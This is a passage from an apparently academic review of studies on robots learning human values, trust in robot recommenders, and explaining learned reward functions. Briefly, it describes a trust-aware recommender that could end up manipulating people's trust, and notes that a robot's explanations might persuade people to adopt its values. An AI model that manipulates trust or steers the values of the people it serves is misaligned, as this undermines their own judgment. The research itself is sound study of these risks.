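The two trust questions don't measure whether the scouts seemed to share the students' priorities, which people might judge separately from trust. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested questionnaire items about perceived alignment on 601 people. Its six scenarios included a household robot and a medical care robot that enforces its purchaser's health goals against the will of the person it looks after. Such items could show whether the students in the proposal-only group thought their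 scouts were well aligned or saw the mismatch and trusted them anyway.

### What else differed between brief and full explanations

The full group judged the scouts' priorities better, but this may not have been because they heard about costs. The full version was also longer and reported how those priorities were changing, which nearly gave away the answer to the slider question. If a player moves the time slider up after reading that the scouts now care more about time, that mainly shows the player read the message.

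That is still useful to know, because it means a robot can make its priorities clear by stating them. But it doesn't show whether people can work out the priorities from costs alone. Experimenters could test this with four groups whose messages include costs, stated priorities, both, or neither, keeping all four messages equally long.

The comparison between brief explanations and none is easier to interpret. The brief sentence added less than two minutes to an average game of about 21 minutes, so extra thinking time probably doesn't explain why the scouts learned so much more from the group that received it. The experiment still doesn't show whether the stated benefit had to be the true reason for the proposal. A sentence about any notable effect of the path, good or bad, might have helped the students judge the path just as well.

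### The 32 students who dropped out of the analysis

Of the 167 students who passed the quiz, Yuan and colleagues removed 19, about equally from the three groups, for failing attention checks during the game. They then removed another 13 as outliers: four from the proposal-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. Outliers were students whose alignment results, at any stage of the game, fell outside the range of the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that range.

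Removing inattentive players is common practice. The outlier rule is more worrying because it excludes people based on the result the experiment was meant to measure. If full explanations badly confused a few students, for instance, the rule could have hidden that.

A rough calculation suggests that the main result, that explanations helped the scouts learn, would hold with the 13 outliers included. Suppose these students' scouts had all ended with a tau of −0.5, which would mean getting three quarters of the pairs wrong. The group averages would then fall from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 to about 0.14, 0.36 and 0.37, and the full group's small lead over the brief group would almost disappear.

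### Assigned values instead of personal ones

The students all pursued priorities that the experimenters had given them, which provided a correct answer to score the robots against. Other researchers use the same method. In *CRED* (2026), a study of how robots can ask better questions about preferences, the experimenters told 25 participants that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy that way. They chose these instructions to define a true reward function, so they could measure how accurately the robot had learned it.

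A student with a list of percentages can look up exactly how much each goal matters, which probably makes the answers more consistent than those of someone judging by their own wishes. But the student also loses nothing if the scouts ignore a bomb, and may therefore answer less carefully. It's hard to say whether explanations would help more or less with people's own values.

Explanations might also change those values. Someone who reads that a thorough search means leaving the gold behind may decide that they want the gold after all. The robot would then have to track changing values, and a higher tau could mean either that it had learned the person's values or that it had persuaded the person to adopt its own. The experiment prevents this by using fixed percentages.

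One of the scout game's designers later worked on *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way for household robots to learn preferences from people's instructions and from adjustments people make, deliberately or not, in daily life. Its experiments concern the robots' task plans.

### A later experiment with a crossed design

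Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, separated two influences on a robot's learning. In their simulation, a robot arm carried a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person. Twelve participants picked the better of two movements, ten times for each of two tasks. Earlier demonstrations had taught the robot one feature poorly, such as the distance from the laptop.

The researchers varied whether the robot started by treating this feature as unknown, instead of relying on what it had wrongly learned from the demonstrations. They also varied whether a message named the feature before the questions began. All 12 participants tried all four combinations. Each change improved the reward function the robot learned, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload participants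 reported.

Each question allowed only two answers, compared with eight possible replies in a round of the scout game, but the explanation still helped the robot learn. An explanation can therefore be useful even when the choice of answers is narrow, at least when it is about the feature that the answer is meant to clarify.

The robots also learned differently. After Merker and colleagues' robot names a feature, it treats the person's answer as a judgment of that feature alone. The scouts interpret a yes or no the same way whether or not they have explained themselves, which may have reduced the benefit of their full explanations.

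The experiment by Merker and colleagues was small, and its participants also worked towards assigned objectives. It included only one kind of explanation, so it doesn't show what a longer message would have added. The researchers also report no measure of trust.

Focusing on one feature also has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, the reward the robot learned improved quickly at first, then got worse as the robot asked more questions. The robot came to give that feature too much weight because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the rest.

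## Whether a robot with matching values is trusted more

The students in the scout game trusted all three versions of the scouts about equally, although some scouts had learned the assigned priorities much better than others. That experiment varied the explanations, and the scouts' values differed only as a side effect. A group at the University of Michigan varied the robot's values directly in two papers. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 students in total. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) adds simulations that also vary the danger of the task.

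### Health against time

The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the probability of a threat. A separate program, the recommender, then advises the soldier either to use an armoured robot or to go in without it. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. The soldier makes the final decision. In both papers, the recommender is the "robot" that people trust or distrust.

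Unlike the scouts' commanders, these participants follow their own priorities. The recommender describes them with a weight w on health and 1 − w on time. In the simulations, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health and deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time, so protection is worth the delay only if

probability of a threat × w > 1 − w

Someone with a health weight of 0.8 wants protection whenever the probability of a threat is above 25%. At a weight of 0.6 the threshold is 67%, and at 0.5 or below, protection is never worth the time.

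### Planning with trust in mind

Advice is useful only if the soldier follows it, so the recommender tracks the soldier's trust as a number between 0 and 1 and uses it when choosing what to recommend. Its estimate is a beta distribution with mean α / (α + β). Each success adds to α and each failure adds to β, by amounts that differ from person to person. Advice succeeds if, given what was inside the building, it was at least as good as the opposite advice according to the soldier's own weights.

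Suppose α is 6 and β is 4, so mean trust is 0.6. If a success adds 2 to α, trust rises to 0.67. If a failure adds 3 to β, it falls to 0.46. The recommender predicts the soldier's response with

P(follow) = trust + (1 − trust) × q

where q is the probability that the soldier would have chosen the same action without advice. It then picks the recommendation with the best total of immediate reward and discounted future reward. Since future reward depends on trust, the recommender may give up a little now to keep the soldier listening. Bhat and Shi describe an earlier robot arm that planned in this way and moved easy objects first to build trust.

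*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an earlier paper by the group, discusses simulations in which such planning could lead the robot to manipulate people's trust, unless it had a separate reward for gaining trust. The simulations used a "reverse psychology" model, in which distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises. In the newer model, people who reject the advice decide for themselves, which removes the problem only as long as the robot's values match the person's.

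A robot also learns less from a person's agreement when that person trusts it more. When the household robot's owner chose the hallway without advice, the probability of "safety-first" rose from 0.5 to 0.82. If the robot recommends the hallway and the owner's trust is 0.6, the same choice raises the probability only to about 0.59, because a trusting owner would probably have agreed whatever their values. If the owner rejects the recommendation, the probability falls to 0.11 at any level of trust below 1.

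### Fixed weights against learned weights

Bhat and Shi compared three recommenders:

- The **non-learner** assumes that the soldier shares its own fixed weights.
- The **non-adaptive learner** infers the soldier's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still recommends what its own fixed weights favour.
- The **adaptive learner** adopts the inferred weights as its own.

Each participant played one mission with each recommender, in a balanced order, and rated their trust after every site. Experiment 1 had 30 participants and started from a good guess about their values, based on data from earlier players, who cared more about health than time. Experiment 2 had 24 participants and started with every health weight equally likely. The fixed weights came from the same starting points, so the fixed health weight in Experiment 2 was the average, 0.5.

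| Average result | Exp. 1, non-learner | Exp. 1, adaptive | Exp. 2, non-learner | Exp. 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74 | 68 | 35 | 61 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
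| Workload | 37 | 39 | 38 | 31 |
| Team performance | 61 | 56 | 46 | 52 |

In Experiment 2, people trusted the adaptive recommender more on all three measures. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but from its means and standard deviations, the gap works out to slightly more than one standard deviation on each trust measure, 1.7 on agreements and 0.6 on workload. The test statistic reported for overall workload (10,872) is evidently a misprint. On the separate workload scales, people felt less frustrated with the adaptive recommender and believed they had performed better.

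Their scores, which combined remaining health and remaining time according to each person's stated priorities, were not significantly better in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the drone's reading and the search times gave people enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same way with every recommender. If so, the adaptive recommender got seven more agreements because it had learned to recommend what people were going to do anyway, and the increase does not show that they obeyed it more.

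In Experiment 1, the recommender had little to learn, and adapting brought no benefit. The only significant difference among seven measures was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive recommender than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suspect that the adaptive recommender's shifting weights made it less predictable. That is plausible, but with seven measures, a single significant result may be due to chance.

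Responsiveness alone doesn't explain Bhat and Shi's results well, although people may like a robot that responds to them, whatever its values. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration*, 24 people used either a responsive robot or a control version, and those with the responsive one scored about 16 points higher on one trust questionnaire. But in Bhat and Shi's work, average trust was higher for the non-learner with good starting weights (0.73) than for the adaptive recommender that started with no information about people's weights (0.65). These were different groups of people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Within Experiment 2, the non-adaptive learner inferred people's weights without acting on them, and people trusted it hardly more than the non-learner (0.45 against 0.42).

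The human study in the 2024 paper is not a replication of Experiment 2, because its 24 participants have the same average age and results, to the last decimal. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* found the same pattern when 12 students tried the three recommenders, but data collection was still under way, so those 12 may be among the 24. The evidence that adapting raises trust in this task may therefore come from only 24 people.

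### Why a mismatch needs danger to cost trust

In the simulations, Bhat and colleagues gave the soldier and the recommender different health weights and varied the probability of a threat at each site. When a cautious soldier worked with a risk-taking recommender, or the reverse, trust could be very low by the end of the mission. Trust fell much further when 70% of sites were likely to hold a threat than when 30% were. At low threat levels, even a badly mismatched recommender kept the soldier's trust.

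This follows from the simulation's penalties, which give a recommender with a health weight of 0.5 no immediate reason to advise protection. For a soldier with a health weight above 0.5, the recommender's advice to go in unprotected is right at every empty site and wrong at every occupied one, so it succeeds about 70% of the time in the safer town and 30% in the more dangerous one. A soldier with a weight below 0.5 would count the same advice as a success everywhere, and in the simulations such soldiers trusted the fixed and adaptive recommenders equally.

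In this model, a difference in values lowers trust only once it leads to advice that visibly fails. "Risk" here means how often threats occur, since each one does the same damage.

Matching values don't guarantee trust. When both the soldier and the recommender were extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The recommender chose actions based on their expected results, but the soldier judged them by their actual results, so using protection at a site that turned out to be empty looked like a waste of time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that a robot should perhaps not fully copy the values of an extremely risk-averse person.

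These results follow from the model's assumption that people gain or lose trust according to how the advice turns out for them, which only an experiment with people can test. In the human study, 23 of the 40 sites held threats, which the researchers treat as high risk, and people trusted the mismatched recommenders less. This supports the claim that a mismatch lowers trust when risk is high. Nobody searched a safer town, so the study did not test the claim that a mismatch lowers trust only a little when risk is low. Running the same mission with threats at only five sites would test it.

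Studies of self-driving cars have varied risk but not values. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people in a driving simulator trusted the car less and took over more often in a high-risk drive than in a low-risk one. The high-risk drive had heavy rain and put half of the participants' pay at risk, but the car also drove worse, swerving slightly towards the lane marking. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* is closer to the simulated pattern. Risk had little or no effect on trust in a reliable car, but it lowered trust in one that performed poorly. If people react to mismatched values as they do to poor driving, a mismatch should also lower trust more when the risk is higher.

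### What this means for the scout game

Yuan and colleagues suggested that the scouts kept people's trust because they rarely failed badly. The search task makes this explanation more plausible. Scouts with the wrong priorities might skip a suspicious device or waste time on gold, but they still crossed the map, so a person who judged them by their visible failures would have had few reasons to distrust them.

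The search task also made failures much easier to notice. After each site, participants rated their trust on a screen that also showed the recommendation, their choice and whether a threat had been present. The scouts' commanders rated their trust only every fifth round and had no comparable feedback on each path. Someone who never learns that a rejected path would have been better can't trust the robot less because of it, however high the stakes.

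The designs also differ in sensitivity. Bhat and Shi's participants each used all three recommenders, so differences in people's general tendency to trust machines largely cancelled out. The scout game compared separate groups, and the mismatch in values was probably milder, because even the scouts that gave no explanations learned something about the assigned values. With 45 students per group, the scout experiment would probably have detected a trust difference as large as the one in Experiment 2, but it could easily have missed one a third that size.

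Low risk could therefore reasonably explain the lack of an effect on trust, but so could weak feedback or a small mismatch in values. A version of the scout game in which ignored bombs sometimes destroy a scout would help to tell these explanations apart, especially if some commanders saw the damage immediately and others only at the end.

### Values in action and values in words

The recommenders never stated their weights or gave reasons for their advice, so people could judge their values only from the recommendations and the outcomes. In this task, a recommender that undervalues health looks much like one that is bad at predicting threats, so the lower trust may reflect doubts about its competence as much as about its priorities.

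Two other studies had machines express values in words. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), five software agents advised 89 people on a hostage rescue. Each agent's advice promoted a different pair of values, from those the participant had ranked highest to those ranked lowest. People trusted an agent more if they felt that it shared their values (Kendall's tau was 0.46), but the agents designed to be most similar to them did not seem the most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some of people's general values, such as self-direction, mattered little in a rescue, and that people sometimes read different values into the advice than its writers had intended. The result is therefore a correlation between trust and perceived similarity, and people who already trusted an agent may have assumed that it shared their values.

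Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, had 17 people interact with two talking robot heads. One related pictures to human experience, such as how wonderful it is to be cared for, and the other commented on colours and other visual features. Most participants (82%) could tell which robot was meant to be aware of values, and they rated it as more loyal. But when only one robot disagreed with their choice of keyword for a picture, they almost never changed it (2.8% of trials for the value-aware robot and 1.0% for the other). The task had no right answers and no stakes, and with so few participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

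Neither Michigan paper can show whether an explanation would strengthen or weaken the link between values and trust. If a recommender said it valued health and time equally, a cautious soldier might lose trust in it before the first injury, and that loss would be well calibrated. The soldier might instead trust it for longer, seeing its failures as the result of a sensible compromise. The trust model can't predict which would happen, because it changes trust only in response to the outcomes of advice. The model in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) could include the effect of explanations, since trust in that model also depends on how the robot responds after a failed delivery. To find out how explanations affect trust, experimenters would have to give matched and mismatched recommenders different explanations, in both a safe town and a dangerous one.

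## Explaining a learned reward function by stating it or by showing behaviour

When a robot learns from a person, as some of the recommenders in the search task did, revealing its weights can help that person decide what to teach it next. Suppose the household robot has learned that its owner wants to protect the laptop, but not that the owner also wants to protect the rug. An owner who knows this could demonstrate a route around the rug instead of more routes around the laptop, which would teach the robot nothing new.

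Sanneman and Shah argue that people will teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its reward function is wrong. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), develops this into a two-way process of the same name. The robot infers the person's values and explains what it has inferred, and the person uses the explanation to decide what to teach next. This works only if the explanation improves the person's understanding and the better understanding improves the teaching. Most of the evidence concerns only whether explanations improve understanding.

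### One reward function in seven forms

Suppose the robot now puts 40% of its weight on keeping water away from the laptop, 30% on speed, 20% on keeping water off the rug and 10% on quiet. Sanneman and Shah classify explanations by the kind of information they give about such a function. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, review the main techniques, which would look like this for the household robot:

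| Form | What the owner sees or hears |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | "Laptop 40%, speed 30%, rug 20%, quiet 10%." |
| Abstraction | "Protecting your belongings 60%, speed and quiet 40%." |
| Reward breakdown | "The hallway earns 0.36 for the laptop, 0.12 for speed, 0.16 for the rug and 0.05 for quiet." |
| Reconciliation | "You seem to think I put the rug ahead of speed. I put speed first." |
| Rationalisation | "I took the hallway because of your laptop." |
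| Policy summary | Videos of the robot carrying water through several different rooms |
| Counterfactual demonstration | The robot's route next to the one it would take if the laptop didn't matter |

The owner can immediately compare a direct statement with their own priorities. The breakdown is harder to interpret because each number combines the weight the robot gives a factor with how well the route does on it. The 0.12 for speed could mean that the robot gives speed little weight or that the hallway is slow.

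Someone who watches videos has to infer the weights from behaviour, and faces the same ambiguity as the robot does when it learns from people. A counterfactual demonstration narrows the possibilities by showing how a single weight affects behaviour.

### Scoring what people understood

Sanneman developed four scores for how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's, one for each test that she and Shah had proposed. A factor analysis of people's results found two underlying components: *feature alignment*, which is agreement about what matters and how much, and *policy alignment*, which is agreement about what to do. Sanneman and colleagues used one score for each component.

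For feature alignment, people rank the features, and the score compares their ranking with the true one, pair by pair:

feature ranking = comparisons found in both rankings / comparisons found in either ranking

Suppose the owner swaps speed and the rug but gets everything else right. Five of the six comparisons match. Together, the two rankings contain seven different comparisons, because "speed above rug" and "rug above speed" count separately, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

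For policy alignment, people demonstrate what they think is the best behaviour:

best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best route is worth 0.70, the worst 0.50 and the owner's choice 0.65, the owner scores 0.75. An owner who ranks speed and the rug in the wrong order can still score 1 on an errand where the mistake doesn't change the best route. Feature alignment is more useful to someone who wants to correct the weights, but policy alignment is enough for someone who only needs to know what the robot will do.

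### More features, more work

Sanneman's experiments varied three kinds of complexity: the number of features in the reward function, the number of tasks a person had to do at once, and the number of robots in the team. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) covers the first and compares a broad range of explanation forms using tests of understanding and measures of mental workload, the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental resources.

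Reward functions with more features led to higher workload and worse understanding. Stating the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, although people who received all or nearly all of the reward information reported higher workload. Among the other kinds of explanation, abstractions supported understanding best. When there were many features, abstractions also lowered workload and people rated them more favourably.

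These results favour stating a reward function over showing behaviour, but the tests may exaggerate the advantage. Someone who has just read four weights can rank them from memory, and the scout game's sliders had the same problem. Asking people to demonstrate the best behaviour is a fairer test, because they must apply the weights to a new problem.

The thesis adds that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user. It also reports that people gave better ratings when more robots shared the work, possibly because several simple plans are easier to follow than a few complicated ones.

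### How much detail to leave out

Researchers had to design the early abstractions by hand. Sanneman and colleagues generate them automatically with the *information bottleneck*, a method that looks for the most useful summary of a given size. It chooses the summary that maximises

informativeness − β × complexity

In this setting, informativeness is the number of bits the summary contains about the reward, and complexity is the number of bits it contains about the features. The constant β sets how heavily the method penalizes each bit of complexity, so a larger β produces fewer, broader groups.

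Suppose four floor tiles are worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.5 and −0.7 to a robot. A map that marks the first two as good and the last two as bad has a complexity of one bit, because it sorts the tiles into two equal groups. Someone who guesses that each tile is worth its group's average (0.8 or −0.6) is off by 0.1 on every tile. A map that pairs the best tile with the worst also has a complexity of one bit, but both of its groups average 0.1, so it doesn't show which tiles to prefer. Sanneman and colleagues call the mean squared error of such guesses *distortion*. It is 0.01 for the first map and 0.5 for the second.

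In their first experiment, 51 people had to find the path from start to goal that collected the most reward on grids of 25 squares. Each square had a hidden reward between −1 and 1. As an explanation, people received a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight groups and gave every square in a group the same colour. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, while others grouped them by row or column, so that distortion could vary separately from complexity. In one grid, values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random.

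A second experiment with 47 people used colours instead of squares. The reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, and people collected coloured samples along a path. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants.

| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
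| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The correlations for ranking and workload were all in the expected direction. People understood less when the map was distorted and worked harder when it was complex. An analysis that combined each person's two answers found a significant effect on workload in both experiments, although the workload results look weak in the table. In the grids, the workload score started at about 80 and rose by about 34 points with each extra bit of complexity, reaching about 147 for a two-bit map.

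The correlation of −0.97 is so strong that it probably reflects the maps more than the people. Ranking two squares by value is easy unless the map shows them in the same colour, in which case nobody can tell which is worth more. The ranking score may therefore depend mainly on how much of the true order the map preserved. The path results are better evidence that people could use what they saw. In the combined grid data, the fitted path score was about 1 (perfect) for an undistorted map and fell by 0.22 for every 0.1 increase in distortion.

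This benefit can easily disappear, as it did in the colour experiment. The heat maps appeared on a colour chart, separate from the grid where people planned their paths, so people had to translate the values from one to the other. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this as one reason why better maps didn't reliably improve path scores. Lucky guesses may be another, since some people found the best path even when the map was useless.

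An abstraction can hide the differences a teacher needs to see, a drawback that neither experiment covers. A robot that puts 10% on the laptop and 50% on the rug would give the same explanation, "protecting your belongings 60%", as one that puts 40% on the laptop and 20% on the rug. An owner who cares far more about the laptop would see nothing wrong with the first robot. The information bottleneck can group features that have similar value to the robot, but it doesn't account for which differences matter to the person.

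### Correct behaviour for the wrong reason

A wrong weight can also stay hidden because the robot has behaved well so far. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), describe a self-driving car that learns from examples in which the driver always stops for a person crossing with dogs. Dogs rarely cross a road alone, so the data contain no such case. At least four reward functions fit the examples:

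| The car has learned to stop for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrians | stops | drives on | drives on |
| pedestrians accompanied by dogs | stops | drives on | drives on |
| pedestrians and dogs | stops | stops | drives on |
| all objects | stops | stops | stops |

The third is the intended one, but someone who watches the car stop for dog walkers can't tell which one it learned. A video of the car meeting a stray dog would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of making it.

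In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), Mahmud and colleagues instead have the car explain its reward in a familiar situation, using *feature attribution*, a set of numbers for how much each feature contributed. In their example, a car that has learned the second function meets a person with dogs. The attributions are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.50 for the two together and 0.10 for the presence of any object. A tester can see from these that dogs count for little on their own, without first having to think of testing the car with a stray dog.

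If the tester rejects the explanation, the program draws another reward function that fits the driving data and shows the explanation it would give. The tester picks the better of the two. The program then updates its beliefs with

P(reward | data, answers) ∝ P(answers | reward) × P(data | reward) × P(reward)

For rewards that are weighted sums, the first factor is zero if a reward function's explanations conflict with any of the tester's answers. A function can therefore fit every driving example and still be ruled out by its explanations. Mahmud and colleagues show that, with randomly generated pairs of explanations, each comparison roughly halves the number of remaining possible reward functions. Removing 90% of them takes four comparisons, and removing 99% takes seven.

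They also prove that a single exact explanation from the tester would identify the intended reward. But for a weighted sum, that explanation is the gradient, which is just the list of weights, and a person who could supply that list wouldn't need a robot to infer it. It is more realistic to ask the tester to choose between two explanations.

The type of attribution matters too. A saliency map, as they define it, drops the plus and minus signs, so it would look the same for a car that avoids dogs and one that heads for them if the weights had the same size. In their analysis, gradients can rule out more reward functions than saliency maps under certain conditions.

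Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five proof-of-concept tasks in which the dangerous areas moved between training and testing. With feedback on explanations, the program ranked new trajectories more accurately than earlier methods that learned only from ranked behaviour, and in most tasks it behaved more safely. These tests evaluated the learned reward and did not measure how often a person would notice that 0.15 is too low for dogs. The workload findings suggest that noticing such errors would get harder as the list of features grew.

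### From better understanding to better teaching

Sanneman and colleagues measured understanding and workload, but their participants weren't teaching anything, so the claim that people who understand a reward function will teach it better is an inference from those results. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes better teaching as one outcome of robots giving feedback on what they have learned, since people can concentrate on what the robot is missing. The scout game is a reason for caution, because its full explanations increased understanding without clearly improving what the scouts learned.

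Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested the teaching step more directly in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. The robot recovered the intended reward better when it named the features it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations of them than when it asked at random. In both this and their coffee-mug experiment, the robot pointed out a gap and asked for help with it. These results don't show that a full list of weights would work as well, because a list leaves the person to find the gap.

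Showing behaviour can also help a teacher judge whether a correction worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the program selected a ready-made agent that agreed well with the corrections so far. Participants knew that this new agent could be worse than the old one.

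One group was told only that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new agents side by side, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Demonstrations on the board with the largest score difference helped people most in judging whether the change was an improvement, especially when the agent had got worse. They also reduced people's tendency to assume that their feedback had helped.

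This helps learning, because a person who rejects a harmful update keeps the robot from adopting it. But the program chose the most revealing board using the scoring rule given to participants, which a robot still learning its owner's values wouldn't have. Such a robot could look for situations where its old and new behaviour differ, but it couldn't tell which differences the owner would care about.

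Without such comparisons, people may think a robot is learning when it is not. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a preliminary review of 20 studies, describes robots that followed a script and learned nothing from their teachers. The robots' gaze and responses still made people behave as if the robots were learning, exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing.

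Experimenters could test the whole argument by giving groups of teachers different explanations of the same faulty reward function: a direct statement, an abstraction, a set of videos, or a message that names only the faulty weight. Each group would teach for the same amount of time, and the experimenters would then compare the rewards the robots learned. This would show whether the form of explanation that people understand best also helps them teach best.

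Knowing the robot's weights may still not be enough. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised study which found that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about how the environment works as well as their wishes. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the robot will spill water on the hallway step. They reject the hallway to protect the floor, and the robot infers that they care more about speed. A list of weights wouldn't correct the owner's mistake, but a prediction that the glass will stay level on the step might.

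## A robot arm that says which preference it is unsure about

With a list of weights, the teacher has to work out what the robot has got wrong. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker and colleagues, presented at a robotics conference in Sydney in July 2026) instead looks for the gap in what it has learned and states it in one sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then demonstrates the task again with that in mind.

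This message is closest to a confidence level, but the robot is unsure about what the person wants, not whether its plan will succeed. The message includes neither a reason nor an outcome. The robot uses it to ask for a correction, so it works only if the robot learns more from what the person does next.

### Indifference or inattention

Merker and colleagues start with an example in which a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a great deal but have been unable to control everything at once. In that second case, the laptop distance is *underspecified*, meaning the demonstrations contain too little information to set its weight.

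Standard methods treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign of a low weight, so the robot would learn to keep the cup upright and pass too close to the laptop. Merker and colleagues' model of the demonstrator adds a separate number for how much attention the person pays to each feature:

P(demonstration) ∝ e^(sum over features of attention × weight × feature value)

The probability of a demonstration depends only on the product of attention and weight. Suppose two possible movements differ only in their distance from the laptop, by one unit. The odds that the person demonstrates the wider one are e^(attention × weight) to 1. The odds are about 1.2 to 1 if the weight is 2 and attention is 0.1, or if the weight is 0.2 and attention is full, at 1. With no attention, the odds are even whatever the weight. More demonstrations of the same kind would give the robot a better estimate of the product,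 but they wouldn't help it separate the two factors.

This is a special case of a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour can't be uniquely divided into what an agent wants and how it plans. Preferring the simplest division doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong divisions are just as simple. An observer must also assume something about the agent. Merker and colleagues' robot relies on the assumption that people attend to a feature when asked to. If they do, the new demonstrations reveal the weight.

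### How the robot finds the gap

People who are controlling a feature tend to produce similar values of it each time, so the method, *ambiguity-sensitive querying*, has the robot measure each feature's variance across the demonstrations. To determine what counts as high variance, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who pursue every possible combination of features. This gives two reference distributions of variance for each feature, one from demonstrators who control it and one from those who ignore it.

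Suppose a person gives five demonstrations, and the robot records two features:

| Feature | Values in the five demonstrations | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt (degrees) | 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Laptop distance (cm) | 10, 30, 20, 45, 20 | 25 | 175 |

Suppose also that, according to the reference distributions, this tilt variance is 9 times as likely if the person was controlling the tilt, and this distance variance is 19 times as likely if the person was neglecting the laptop. The robot scores every possible set of neglected features by multiplying these likelihoods. If all four sets were equally probable at the start, the result is:

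| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance only | 9 × 19 = 171 | 85.5% |
| Both | 1 × 19 = 19 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5% |
| Cup tilt only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5% |

The robot picks the most probable set and puts its name into a fixed sentence. Suppose the person responds with three new demonstrations that pass the laptop at 45, 50 and 49 cm, but tilts the cup more while concentrating on the distance. If the robot pooled all eight demonstrations, the average distance would be only 34 cm, and the extra tilt would make tilt look less important. To avoid this, the robot assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop and much attention to tilt in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. It then learns each weight mainly from the demonstrations in which it assumes the person attended to that feature.

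Features that people ignore because they don't matter, such as the distance from an apple, also vary widely. To keep the robot from asking pointless questions, a language model (GPT-5.2) first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

The variance test probably misses gaps in teaching that produce no variation. If the laptop always stood in a far corner during teaching, the arm would pass it at roughly the same distance every time, and the robot would register that distance as one the person had been controlling. Merker and colleagues mention two causes of poor teaching, objects at the edge of the workspace and divided attention, and their test is better suited to the second.

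### Tests with simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. To score the method, they ranked the test movements by the robot's learned reward and took the true reward of the top 20, scaled by the range of true rewards among all the test movements.

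The method did better than asking about random features, no matter which single feature the teacher had neglected, and it came close to a version that was given the right feature in advance. It also did better than random questions when the teacher had neglected two features, though how much better depended on the pair. The results held when the researchers added four irrelevant objects for the language model to filter out. But asking about a neglected feature is not always worthwhile. When that feature was height above the table, the robot scored well before asking anything, because movements that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

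These simulated teachers attended only to the features the robot named, which is close to what the robot's learning rule assumes. The results show that the method works when people respond as expected. Merker and colleagues consider this a conservative test because real people would probably still attend somewhat to the other features and so give more informative demonstrations. But real people can also misunderstand the request, which the simulated teachers could not.

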